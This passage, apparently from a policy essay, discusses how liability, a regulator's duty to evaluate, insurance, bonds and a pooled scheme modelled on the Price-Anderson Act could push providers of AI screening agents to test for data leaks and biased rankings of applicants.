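Liability also depends on someone noticing the harm. In the earlier example, the remote provider's agent could cause $900,000 of expected harm in a year. If only 2% of that harm led to compensation, the provider would expect to pay $18,000, and it would save money by skipping the $20,000 test. The true share may be lower than 2%, because few applicants learn that an agent ranked them. A provider that needs money this month may also care little about a lawsuit three years away.

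Under a duty to evaluate, a regulator could fine any provider of screening agents that has no test results, even if nobody has complained.

### Insurance and bonds

Insurance can also make a provider pay for the risk of a leak before one happens. Suppose a directory listed only providers with $1 million of insurance. An insurer would charge the small provider at least $10,000 a year to cover its untested agent, but much less after a security review, so the provider would gain by paying $2,000 for the review. The insurer would have reason to check that the review was competent, because it would pay for any leak. A provider abroad could buy cover from an insurer that applicants can sue in their own country.

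When hiring, the recruiting assistant could ask the insurer whether the provider's policy is valid and covers this kind of work. A signed card alone cannot prove that the policy is still valid, since the provider may have stopped paying.

A bond is simpler. The provider deposits money with a third party, which pays it out if the provider causes harm. The deposit has to be large enough to change the provider's behaviour. With a 1% chance of a leak, the $2,000 review pays for itself only if the provider has at least $200,000 at stake. Most small companies couldn't set that much aside, so they would probably pay a bonding company to guarantee it, and the bonding company would want to examine them first.

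Insurers may struggle to price this risk. Keith reports that experts at a congressional panel in October 2026 discussed mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI harm, based on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance and liability for nuclear power. They warned that AI changes quickly and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. If 1,000 insured agents each have an independent 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 run on one model and a single flaw affects them together, the average cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion, which it might not survive.

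Under the Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear operator buys private insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. A similar pool for remote agents could pay larger claims than one provider's insurance would, and it would give providers a reason to care about one another's safety. It would suit data leaks better than biased rankings, which almost never lead to a claim. Insurers have little reason to test for bias if they rarely pay for it, so insurance would not replace a legal duty to test screening agents for bias.
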